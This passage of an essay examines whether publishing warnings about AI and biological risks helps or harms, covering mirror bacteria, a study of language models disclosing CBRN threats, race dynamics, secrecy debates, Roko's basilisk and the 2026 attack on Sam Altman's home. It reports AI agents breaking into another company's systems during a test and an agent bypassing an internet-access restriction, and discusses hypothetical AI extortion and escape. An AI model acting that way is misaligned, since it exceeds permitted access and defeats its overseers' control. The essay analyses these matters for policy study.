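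Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began investigating the risk at about the same time, with money from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he shared his worries with David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman asked ecologists and immunologists, who couldn't reassure him either. A growing group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to refute the hypothesis. Before publishing, its members briefed the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and several governments. Thirty-eight scientists signed *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science* accompanied by a 299-page technical report.

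This history is evidence against the idea that defenders get most of the benefit from a general warning. The general warning had been in print for over 30 years and had stopped nobody. People who had planned to work towards mirror cells changed their minds after tracing the causal pathway through several fields and finding no step where it failed.

The *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria* (2024) acknowledges that its release draws attention to something destructive, and that doing so is not always the best approach. It gives two reasons for disclosure in this case.

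One reason to publish was that well-meaning scientists would otherwise probably create mirror bacteria. Many regarded mirror life as a long-term goal, and several funders supported steps towards it. Scientists might even have added some of the most dangerous traits just to make the bacteria easier to grow.

The other reason was that the report gave malicious groups little they could act on soon. Creating a mirror bacterium within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists, a large budget and free access to specialised supplies, and a malicious group could hardly manage that alone. It would remain this difficult if responsible scientists refrained from developing certain components. The authors wanted scientists to start discussing that restraint before the work became easier.

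Mirror life doesn't exist, so people can defend against it simply by not building it. That required cooperation from a fairly small number of researchers and funders, nearly all of whom had no wish to cause harm. Publication could therefore help defenders, even though mirror life ought to be a bad case for it in Shevlane and Dafoe's terms. Most existing antibiotics would probably not work, and even specially made ones would do much less without help from the immune system. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss unintended harm only in an appendix, but preventing it was the first reason to publish on mirror life.

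The argument about misuse is weaker. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* reports that George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, has said a sufficiently mischievous person could already start from published research. The technical barrier will also fall as related research advances, and the warning will still be in print.

Institutions responded fairly quickly. Scientists met in Manchester in 2025 to discuss safety and ethics, according to Nautilus' *What to know about mirror life*. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a commentary by people who helped to host a later meeting in Singapore, lists the main steps of 2026:

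- In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum on how to govern them.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee called for a precautionary global moratorium.
- In July the United States prohibited federal funding for the creation of mirror organisms.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large private funders have also said they won't pay for research that leads to a mirror microbe. But there is no binding worldwide ban, and many of the funding rules don't apply to privately funded work.

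Scientists still disagree about which earlier steps to stop. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who helped write the warning, would stop short of making mirror versions of ribosomes, the machinery cells use to make proteins. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China says that mirror ribosomes could help produce medicines, and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present science. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin doubts that mirror life will arrive soon and told Ornes that it was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. If the sceptics are right, the warning may mainly discourage useful research.

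The public record contains good evidence that publication changed what funders and governments do, but almost none about how it affected attackers. Nobody is known to have started a mirror-life weapons programme because of the report, though the report is less than two years old, and a group that took up the idea would have no results yet.

The parallel with AI is also imperfect. Mirror bacteria have no known use that would outweigh the risk, so funders lose little by giving them up. AI companies earn a great deal from the systems that risk models identify as dangerous, so a warning alone is less likely to make them stop.

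### Whether language models could find the threat unaided

While the mirror-life report was still private, Esvelt used it to test whether AI could reveal a danger that the public hardly knew about. He asked biologists, some with AI help, what would happen if somebody released a mirror-image version of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, describes the results. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

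The twelve participants had graduate training in biology and knew nothing of the report. For an hour, ten of them used the web and Claude Sonnet 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models, and two used the web alone. Esvelt graded their answers against the report's conclusions on a scale of 100. The ten with AI averaged 28.5, and the two without it averaged 43.5. The 2010 *Wired* article, graded the same way, scored 36.

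Sonnet often told participants that mirror bacteria would starve, and most accepted this. Esvelt then questioned the model himself. He tried not to give it hints, but he asked for examples and asked it to reconsider its claims, whether right or wrong. After 15 minutes, Sonnet's summary scored 80.2. Haiku 3.5, a smaller model from the same company, scored about 5 under similar questioning and kept repeating that mirror bacteria could not survive anywhere.

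Esvelt proposed four stages from this:

| Stage | Who can get a correct account of the threat from the model | Example in the study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, not even an expert who already knows of it | Haiku 3.5 |
| 2 | An expert who already knows of it | Sonnet 3.5 |
| 3 | An expert who doesn't know of it | None |
| 4 | An unskilled person who doesn't know of it | None |

Esvelt calls the experiment a case study, and comparing ten people with two can show very little about the average benefit of AI. Language models graded the passages, which Sonnet itself had selected. Esvelt could not rule out that he had leaked hints or helped one model more than the other. The gap between 80 and 5 is still too large to dismiss, but it may partly reflect his skill at steering a conversation away from dead ends. He also notes that a later model could skip a stage.

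The question also named the organism. Even a perfect answer would have shown only that a model can explain a threat someone points out, which is easier than thinking of mirror life among everything else that might go wrong.

Both models are from 2024 and are now well out of date. No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on stronger models. Simply repeating it would no longer measure the same thing, because newer models may have learned about mirror life from the report itself and could score well from memory instead of reasoning. A fair test needs another serious threat that experts understand and have kept private.

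If later models do reach Stage 3, secrecy will mostly just delay attackers. To use invented numbers, an attacker with a 5% chance each year of working out a threat for himself would take 20 years on average. If AI raised the yearly chance to 50%, the average would fall to two years. Two years is plenty of time to patch a program, but probably too little to develop a vaccine or negotiate a treaty.

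Stage 2 models may already make partial secrecy less useful. Sonnet supplied much of the causal pathway once its user knew which answers to distrust. If an official statement called an organism dangerous without explaining why, a skilled reader might therefore be able to recover the reasons from a chatbot. The study is only weak evidence for this, because Esvelt had spent years on the subject and knew far more than such a statement would reveal.

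Developers could try to stop their models from explaining such threats, but they can't block an answer they don't know is dangerous. Esvelt suggests that developers invite biologists who have private concerns to test new models in secure conditions. He also proposes having some AI systems explore many lines of questioning while others, which experts have trained to recognise a particular secret, check the transcripts. Both proposals would expose the secret to a few more people or machines, so they depend on very good security.

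Defenders could ask the same models the same questions, so they too would learn less from a publication. But a private answer from a chatbot would not have had the effect of the mirror-life report. Funders and governments acted after dozens of respected scientists had publicly endorsed the same conclusion.

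## How warnings about powerful AI can speed up its development

Many people who read warnings about AI may want the technology described, unlike those who read the warning about mirror life. A company or government that reads about an enormously powerful technology may decide to build it sooner, even if the writer hoped to discourage people.

Warnings about powerful AI can speed up its development in three ways. They can draw attention to what developers could gain by building it. They can persuade readers that a rival will build it if they don't. And if they accurately explain why present systems fall short, they can show developers what to fix. Developers who respond in these ways need not wish to do harm, and may sincerely share the writer's fears.

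### Whether warnings inspired the leading laboratories

People who claim that warnings made powerful AI look like a prize worth pursuing usually point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped the laboratory DeepMind raise money, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

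Hagey (2025) gives a similar account in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*. Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's founders, influenced the financier Peter Thiel's early AI investments, and helped put DeepMind in touch with Thiel. But Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up "the singularity", the moment when machine intelligence would surpass ours, and only later became a pessimist. People who discovered AGI through his early work may have been attracted by its promised benefits, in which case their example is not evidence about the effect of warnings.

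Altman's emails from 2015, which became public through a lawsuit, are better evidence than his later remark because he wrote them before he knew the outcome. In May of that year he told Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit to ensure that the technology belonged to the world.

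A month later the two men discussed a letter calling for regulation. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* shows Altman proposing to hold the letter until the new laboratory was under way, then release it with a message about the constraints the world needed for safety. Musk agreed. In November, according to emails OpenAI has published, Altman planned a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The founders took the danger seriously enough to plan for it, but they put building the laboratory ahead of publishing their warning.

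The emails show that fear of AI accompanied the decision to build it, but not that the fear caused the decision. Altman was asking Musk for support, so he had good reason to describe the project in terms that would appeal to someone worried about AI. His 2023 remark may have been partly a tease, since it was about a prominent critic of companies like his.

Founders can sincerely say what inspired them, but they can't say how much warnings sped up AI development, because they don't know what they would have done otherwise or who would have started a similar laboratory in their place. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so at least one rich company was interested in the technology before OpenAI existed. Warnings may have influenced who ran the early laboratories much more than when the technology arrived. Some people in AI safety count that influence as a success, because they think laboratories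 with no interest in the risks would otherwise have taken the lead.

Believing the warnings didn't stop people from building powerful AI. Co-founders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Paige Hagy (2023) wrote in Fortune that Musk and Altman agreed that AI could wipe out humanity, and were racing each other to build a safe superintelligent AI for that reason.

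### Powerful and dangerous

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has distinguished between spreading the idea that AI is powerful and spreading the idea that it is dangerous. People who hear only that AI will be powerful have a reason to invest in it, but they would also have a reason to hesitate if they understood that its builders might lose control of it, since building it first might not benefit them.

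Nobody can explain how an AI system might overpower humanity without describing a very capable system, and readers can focus on the danger or the capability, whichever suits them. In June 2026, for example, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke at Stanford about his fear of a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories. In the same talk, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. A regulator would probably remember the warning, while an investor would probably remember the predicted impact.

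Warnings also differ in what they describe as the danger. A warning that an AI system will escape everybody's control makes building one less attractive, whereas a warning that a hostile government will use AI to dominate the world leaves it as attractive as before and adds a reason to build it first. The second kind of warning may be true and may deserve publication, but describing AI as dangerous in this sense does not discourage a race.

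### What competition does to safety

Altman had already reasoned this way about Google in his emails. In 2016, Musk wrote that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be really bad news if the company won, Tom's Hardware reports. According to OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), he later tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla because he thought Tesla offered the only hope of rivalling Google.

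In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss the risks of an actual race and the risks of merely talking about one as such thinking spreads. These include an incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict, in the extreme case a pre-emptive attack. Talk can have these effects before anybody is racing. A laboratory that wrongly believes a competitor is about to overtake it may skip a month of testing, and the competitor, seeing the early release, may do the same.

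Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, and otherwise works as intended.

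A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If enmity is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters. If µ is large, the more skilled team will usually win whatever the others do, but if µ is small, a team can easily get ahead by taking risks.

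Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by departing alone. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/µ.
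- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be riskier, so it loses ε/n.

The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to less safety. With two teams and a µ of 0.5, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 halves the safety level from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Race rhetoric that turns competitors into enemies would therefore be dangerous even if it told them nothing about each other's progress.

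If everyone knows every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to keep its own safety low enough that the runner-up has no reason to cut safety further and overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can draw level only by choosing a safety level Δ below the leader's. The runner-up is indifferent between doing this and losing when the leader's safety is Δ/e, where e is the enmity between teams, so the leader goes no higher than that. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

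There is also a case in between, where each team knows only its own capability. More capable teams then take more precautions, because they expect to win without gambling. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

| Teams, enmity and µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
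| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, disaster is never more likely when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' strength than when they know something, a result Armstrong and colleagues call an information hazard. But once teams know their own strength, learning about their rivals can raise or lower the risk. In the first row of the table, it raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. In the last row, where enmity is lower and risk-taking matters more, it reduces the chance from 78% to 67%. It can reduce the chance because a weak team that knows only its own weakness will take risks, but has less need to if it can see that its rivals are far weaker.

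The model covers only information about capabilities, such as a report that a rival is close to a breakthrough. It has no place for a report that the technology is dangerous, because it assumes every team already knows exactly how much risk it runs by cutting corners. Real developers may not know this, and if they underestimate the risk, an accurate warning could make them more careful. The model can't represent that benefit. It also doesn't represent time. Teams decide how safe to be, but not whether to enter the race or how much to spend, so the model is more useful for explaining why a race would be dangerous than how a warning might start one.

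The answer also depends on how hostile and how far behind the weaker side is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a related analysis of rival states, a very hostile state fairly close behind the leader will cut corners to gain an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. A less hostile or much weaker state doesn't use the risky technology until it has caught up. Withholding information could therefore be harmful in the first case and prudent in the second.

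### The American race with China

The best evidence that beliefs about powerful AI can contribute to a race comes from Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026), three ideas became popular among American policymakers after ChatGPT's release in 2022: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. All three had long appeared in writing about AI risk. Officials in the Biden administration concluded that the United States had to stop China from getting AGI first.

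The article connects the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China with officials including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on catastrophic risks, also supported think tanks that appear to have shaped the administration's views. It is also the main funder of Transformer, as the article discloses. The administration introduced the restrictions a month before ChatGPT came out, so the excitement that followed can't explain them. They were also an attempt to slow China down. A government that believes it is in a race may hold back its rival as well as speed up its own work, so the net effect on the technology is hard to work out.

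In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner warned about powerful AI and also made a fairly complete case for investing in it. He warned that the survival of the free world was at stake, and called for a trillion dollars' worth of computing and energy infrastructure to beat China. He then started an investment fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

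But the companies had been using the race as an argument for years, often without mentioning catastrophe. Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a campaign that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for made the same argument against a California bill that would have required safety tests. Companies dislike regulation and want government contracts, which is a much simpler explanation for both cases than the influence of AI risk literature.

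The Trump administration makes this explanation more convincing. Several of its officials don't believe AGI is near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction. Yet the administration's 2025 plan opens by announcing a race for "global dominance" in AI. So warnings about AGI can't be the only thing keeping the race going, though they may have helped start it.

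It is doubtful that China is running the same race. Its main plan for spreading AI through the economy doesn't mention AGI, and its government hasn't pooled computing power, as a serious state effort would require. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want AGI, but those companies invest a fraction of what American companies do. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the forthcoming paper behind the Transformer article, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He has been making this case since 2018, so the article isn't an independent check on his earlier work. Contributors to an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) also object to treating AI as a contest that one country must win at another's expense.

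A remark at a 2025 conference in Shanghai suggests how the fiction of a race could come true. A Chinese participant said that the first line of the American plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If they lose that argument, American officials will have better grounds for believing in the race.

### Telling developers what their systems lack

An explanation of how an AI system could cause harm may also help developers make it more capable. Suppose a safety researcher writes that an AI agent can't yet run a long criminal operation because it forgets what it did the day before. Anyone assessing the danger needs to know this, but a developer could also learn from it that better memory would make the product more capable. A good explanation of why the agent forgets might suggest how to improve its memory.

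The usual answer is that the big companies employ excellent researchers who have already thought of everything an outsider might suggest. Some writers on AI safety don't find this reassuring, because a large company can't pursue all of the dozens of problems it could work on, and its researchers pay attention to what other people are talking about. This makes Bostrom's attention hazard relevant to engineers who have a budget to act on what they read. An essay that singles out the right problem could speed up their work even if everybody at the company had already heard of it.

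The speculative posts worth publishing are those that are right and change people's minds, and these could also help a developer. A post that is probably wrong and that few people will read is less likely to help a developer, but there is also little reason to publish it.

Another, less convincing argument is that people who oppose rapid AI development may well have better ideas than the companies about how to build AI, if they are right that the companies have misunderstood something important about it. But a person can notice that a bridge is unsafe without knowing how to build a longer one, and most ideas for improving AI fail when tested.

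*Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, gives examples of publications that probably spread capabilities. OpenAI's release of its language model GPT-3 likely sped up the arrival of similar models by attracting publicity and revealing technical insights. The 2022 Chinchilla paper, which showed that developers had been training large models on too little text, may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful ones. Both came from laboratories that were trying to make AI more capable, and both drew on expensive experiments. It is much harder to find a case in which an account of AI risk gave developers something they needed to build more capable systems.

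### Whether to stop publishing ideas about AI

The most restrictive position is that safety researchers should publish almost no ideas about AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, moved partway towards this in 2018, when it began keeping most new results private by default. Supporters of the position see AI safety as a race between alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and capabilities research, which aims to make those systems more powerful. They think the date alignment succeeds matters only relative to the date somebody builds a system that nobody can control.

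On this view, nearly all publications help capabilities research more than alignment research. Far more people work on capabilities, with far more money, so more of them will use any useful insight. Alignment probably also requires more steps that must be done in sequence, which adding researchers can't speed up. Even research into how AI systems work internally, which sounds like safety research, could help a company build a more powerful system.

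Supporters of secrecy also object to publicizing ideas that are already public, because drawing attention to a known idea can still increase risk (an "attention hazard"). They think labeling an idea as frightening doesn't help, since developers can infer from the label that it is powerful. They accept that secrecy would slow alignment research and that researchers have few good ways to share results privately, but they think the current openness is worse.

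Other safety researchers reply that useful ideas about capabilities are much rarer than this assumes. AI researchers see a constant stream of proposals and ignore nearly all of them unless a respected colleague or a successful experiment supports them. Knowledge of which ideas work is scarce, and an essay without experiments can't provide it. Critics also doubt that anyone can think well about alignment while afraid to discuss AI, or clearly define which research has to be secret. For example, a project on computer-generated music can't endanger anyone but does attract money to the field, so it isn't obvious whether it should be secret.

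Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argues for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). His argument covers a narrower class of information, mainly tests of what existing models can and can't do. He would also include small improvements in the design of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps) if they were hard to separate from the test results.

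He accepts that such information can speed up AI development, but thinks people overestimate how much. The companies pushing hardest are already short of chips, money and trained staff, so making them keener has little effect. They also know their own models well, so published test results mostly inform outsiders, including governments. And people tend to find the same ideas independently. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had separately discovered that making the model reason in steps helped.

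Christiano also thinks that slower progress later will offset some of the speedup, because developers who make the easy improvements to agents now can't make them later, when the systems are more dangerous. He guesses that bringing progress forward by one day would delay later progress by half a day, though he regards anything from 0 to 0.9 of a day as reasonable. He also guesses that a day is worth about twice as much when AI systems are very powerful, because researchers will have realistic systems to study. On these figures, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now. Across his range, the result would vary from the loss of a full day at 0 to a clear gain at 0.9.

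The argument about agents depended on companies investing little in them in 2023. Agents have since become one of their main products, so many of the easy improvements have presumably been made.

Christiano's case for the benefits of sharing information about capabilities has held up better. Developers who underestimate a model may protect it badly against theft, or wrongly assume that it can't tell a test from real use. Governments are more likely to act when they can see what the systems do. Christiano's "wild guess" is that the benefits are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster development. He has no measurements to support this, and his estimate could have been biased because he had encouraged the creation of ARC Evals, a team that tests models' capabilities. He says he backed the project because he already believed in the benefits.

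The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different kinds of information. A test result showing that agents fail at week-long tasks lets the public judge how worried to be, and gives developers little that they couldn't find out for themselves. A detailed diagnosis of the failure, with a proposed remedy, is most useful to someone with the computers to try it. Christiano's argument is strong for the test result, and the case for silence is strongest for the remedy. The restrictive position is weakest in treating the direction of an effect as nearly all that matters. If its supporters considered only the effect on AI research, they would reject a publication that brought dangerous AI forward by a minute and a good safety law forward by a year.

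### Warnings, incidents and responses in 2026

Events in 2026 seem to count against the view that warnings mainly speed up AI development. If that view were right, development should have accelerated without restraint that year, because the warnings came from the companies themselves. They included an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* and a September essay by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

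OpenAI also paused some of its training, but the dates suggest that Amodei's essay wasn't the reason. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August, several weeks before the essay appeared. It announced a broader pause in late September, which was after the essay but also days after another agent bypassed a restriction on its internet access. Both pauses are therefore better evidence that companies respond to incidents than that they respond to warnings.

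Warnings may still have contributed. An engineer who has read about AI systems escaping control is more likely to see a break-in as a reason to stop training rather than an ordinary software fault. The incidents probably also made the warnings more persuasive and may have prompted some of them. Nobody can separate these effects by looking at one company over one summer.

The US government's response was mixed. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. He also vowed never to "stifle" AI, and had said days earlier that the United States would not slow down. His refusal fits the fear that warnings convince politicians that AI is powerful but not that it is dangerous. But it is no evidence that the new warnings made him want to go faster, because his administration had already announced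 its race for AI dominance in 2025.

He was also willing to talk with China despite the rivalry. Transformer reported in May that the two countries were considering official discussions about AI. In September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a continuing dialogue between the two governments.

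## How warnings can lead to extortion, violence or pre-emptive attack

Some people may respond to a warning about AI with threats or force, whereas a company that responds by speeding up its work is at least trying to build something useful. People can make threats or use force without technical knowledge, as long as somebody takes the danger seriously.

### Threats that need an informed target

Bostrom pointed out that blackmail works only if the target believes the blackmailer has something damaging to release, so she is safe from him until she learns of the threat. Ignorance can also help in the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who wears a blindfold can't judge when to swerve, so a rational opponent who sees the blindfold will give way. Bostrom calls the general problem a "commitment hazard", the risk that learning something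 will make it harder to commit credibly to a course of action.

Suppose a criminal threatens to release a dangerous AI system unless a government pays him. An official who has never heard that AI could cause a catastrophe will probably ignore the threat. One who has read a respected risk model may consider paying, even if the criminal has no such system and couldn't build one. But the same model could help the official recognize that the criminal is bluffing, because it describes what he would need. A vague warning is therefore more useful to this kind of extortionist than a detailed one, whereas detail usually makes information more useful for misuse.

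### Roko's basilisk

The most famous extortionist in writing about AI is a hypothetical future AI. A user called Roko described it in July 2010 in a post on Less Wrong, the community blog that Yudkowsky founded. Readers later named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger. Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk*, an encyclopedia-style article, reconstructs the argument and what followed.

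Roko started from the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle about rational choice in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard account among specialists, each player should defect because defecting pays more whatever the other does ($15 instead of $10, or $1 instead of nothing).

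That advice looks poor when the other player is an exact copy who will make the same choice. Both players will then get $10 or both will get $1, so cooperating is better. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative called timeless decision theory, which takes such connections between choices into account. Under this theory, two players who know enough about each other's reasoning can cooperate even if they live centuries apart.

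Roko applied this to a future AI that wants what is best for humanity:

1. The AI would want people to have created it as early as possible.
2. It couldn't change the past, but people in the past could try to predict how it would behave, and could act on their predictions.
3. It might therefore commit itself to punishing people who had known about existential risks but had not given all their disposable income to reducing them.
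4. The threat could influence only people who had thought about it, so they would be the ones the AI punished.

If the argument were right, Roko's post would have endangered everyone who read it. He concluded that nobody should build an AI with that goal. Many later accounts wrongly present his argument as an appeal for donations to AI research.

Roko mentioned that someone at Yudkowsky's institute had suffered terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject from Less Wrong for about five years. The ban made the basilisk famous. People on other websites assumed that Less Wrong's users accepted the argument, when most of them had rejected it, and the ban kept the users from correcting the mistake on their own site. By 2014 Slate was calling it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

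Most commentators think the argument fails, mainly because the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the threat. Once the AI exists, punishing people would use up resources and couldn't change what they had already done. An AI that followed timeless decision theory might still carry out its threats in some circumstances, but only if the people it threatened could predict its behavior very accurately. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to be blackmailed this way even if they tried. The AI would do best if people believed it would punish them but it never did.

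People can also make threats pointless by refusing to give in to them. Yudkowsky has illustrated this with two people who must agree on how to divide $10 or get nothing. He considers $5 fair. If the other person demands $6, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demand then earns the other person, on average, slightly less than

$6 × 5/6 = $5

which is no better than asking for a fair share. The refusals are costly, since Yudkowsky's own average falls from $5 to about $3.33. But someone who knows his policy has no reason to demand more than $5. Nobody has proved that this approach protects against every kind of blackmail.

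If the argument is wrong, the basilisk isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, but it could still frighten people who believed it. The blogger Ziz LaSota wrote that she had come to believe hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Yudkowsky said in 2014 that, as far as he knew, nobody "has actually been bitten" by the basilisk. That is true of the AI's punishments, but people did have nightmares about the idea.

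Yudkowsky later explained that he had never thought Roko's version was correct. He deleted the post because he feared that some unknown variant might work, and he saw no benefit in reading about any of them that would justify even a small chance of harm. This reasoning works only when the information has no benefits. A model of how a real AI system might escape its developers' control could help someone prevent the escape, so a small chance of harm doesn't settle whether to publish it.

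### Keeping scenarios of extreme suffering private

Yudkowsky has also argued that experts on such hazards should never discuss them in public, even to explain why one fails, in case a reader finds a way to repair it. When he broke this rule to explain what was wrong with the basilisk, he said he was leaving out other obstacles in case his reasoning had a flaw. Readers therefore can't judge whether the withheld reasons are sound.

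Some people who study s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, are reluctant to discuss certain scenarios. They worry in particular about an AI system that threatens to create vast numbers of suffering digital minds unless people obey it. They fear that describing this scenario in public might give a future system the idea.

Advocates of open discussion reply that the idea is too obvious to hide. Religions have threatened people with eternal torment for thousands of years, and drug cartels routinely threaten their victims' families. A system much more intelligent than humans would hardly need to read an essay to think of making such threats.

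They also point out that the threat would be a strange choice. A president who heard that 10<sup>50</sup> simulated beings were about to suffer for a billion years would probably ignore it, whereas a threat to one identifiable citizen shortly before an election would get attention. Anyone willing to torture simulated minds could also threaten the listener's children, job or reputation, which would take fewer resources and be more likely to succeed.

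They also argue that a small, closed group is unlikely to solve such a difficult problem. The group could be wrong about which scenarios matter, and an outsider who might have noticed the mistake would never see the work.

These are good arguments for discussing the general idea, but they are less convincing for discussing details, such as which threat would work best on a particular official, because details may be hard to work out even when the general idea is ancient. If, as the second argument holds, the threat works only on people who care about simulated minds, then researchers who persuade more people to care give an extortionist more targets. But people can hardly adopt a policy of refusing such threats if they haven't heard of them. A sensible compromise might be to publish the general problem and the possible defences, but withhold the most persuasive versions of the threat. No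 one has data on whether this would reduce the risk, because no AI system has yet made such a threat in earnest.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

People who fear AI have already committed violence. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026), it set fire to a security gate, and guards quickly put out the fire. Nobody was hurt.

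Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters about three miles away. Prosecutors allege that he went there less than an hour after the attack and told security guards he wanted to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. Officials say he was carrying a document about AI's supposed risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", a phrase that OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes from the federal criminal complaint. Prosecutors also say that the document listed AI executives' names and addresses, and that in it he encouraged others to continue his work.

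Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May to state charges including attempted murder and attempted arson, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). Federal prosecutors have separately charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, said that he had publicly campaigned for peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, and that his actions came from a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm". ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that by July she was saying he had been in acute psychosis at the time, and that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

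If the allegations are correct, the man accused of attacking Altman was afraid that AI would wipe out humanity, and this fear helped determine whom he attacked. He might still have been violent without it, since someone in a psychotic state may find a target in whatever frightens him, and AI was in the news. Illness could also have made him more likely to be violent, while his belief about AI led him to target Altman.

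Two days later, police arrested two people after a shooting near the same house. Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had been aiming at Altman's home, and the authorities soon released both without charge. The shooting is therefore not good evidence of violence motivated by fear of AI.

Some people in Silicon Valley responded to the firebombing by accusing AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Others blamed the protest group Stop AI, the news media, or Altman himself for stoking fear of the technology. Altman suggested that a critical profile in The New Yorker might have contributed, and he posted a photograph of his husband and young son, hoping to discourage the next attacker. But he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified", so the victim agreed with at least part of the warning that people blamed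 for the attack.

### Whether dire warnings license violence

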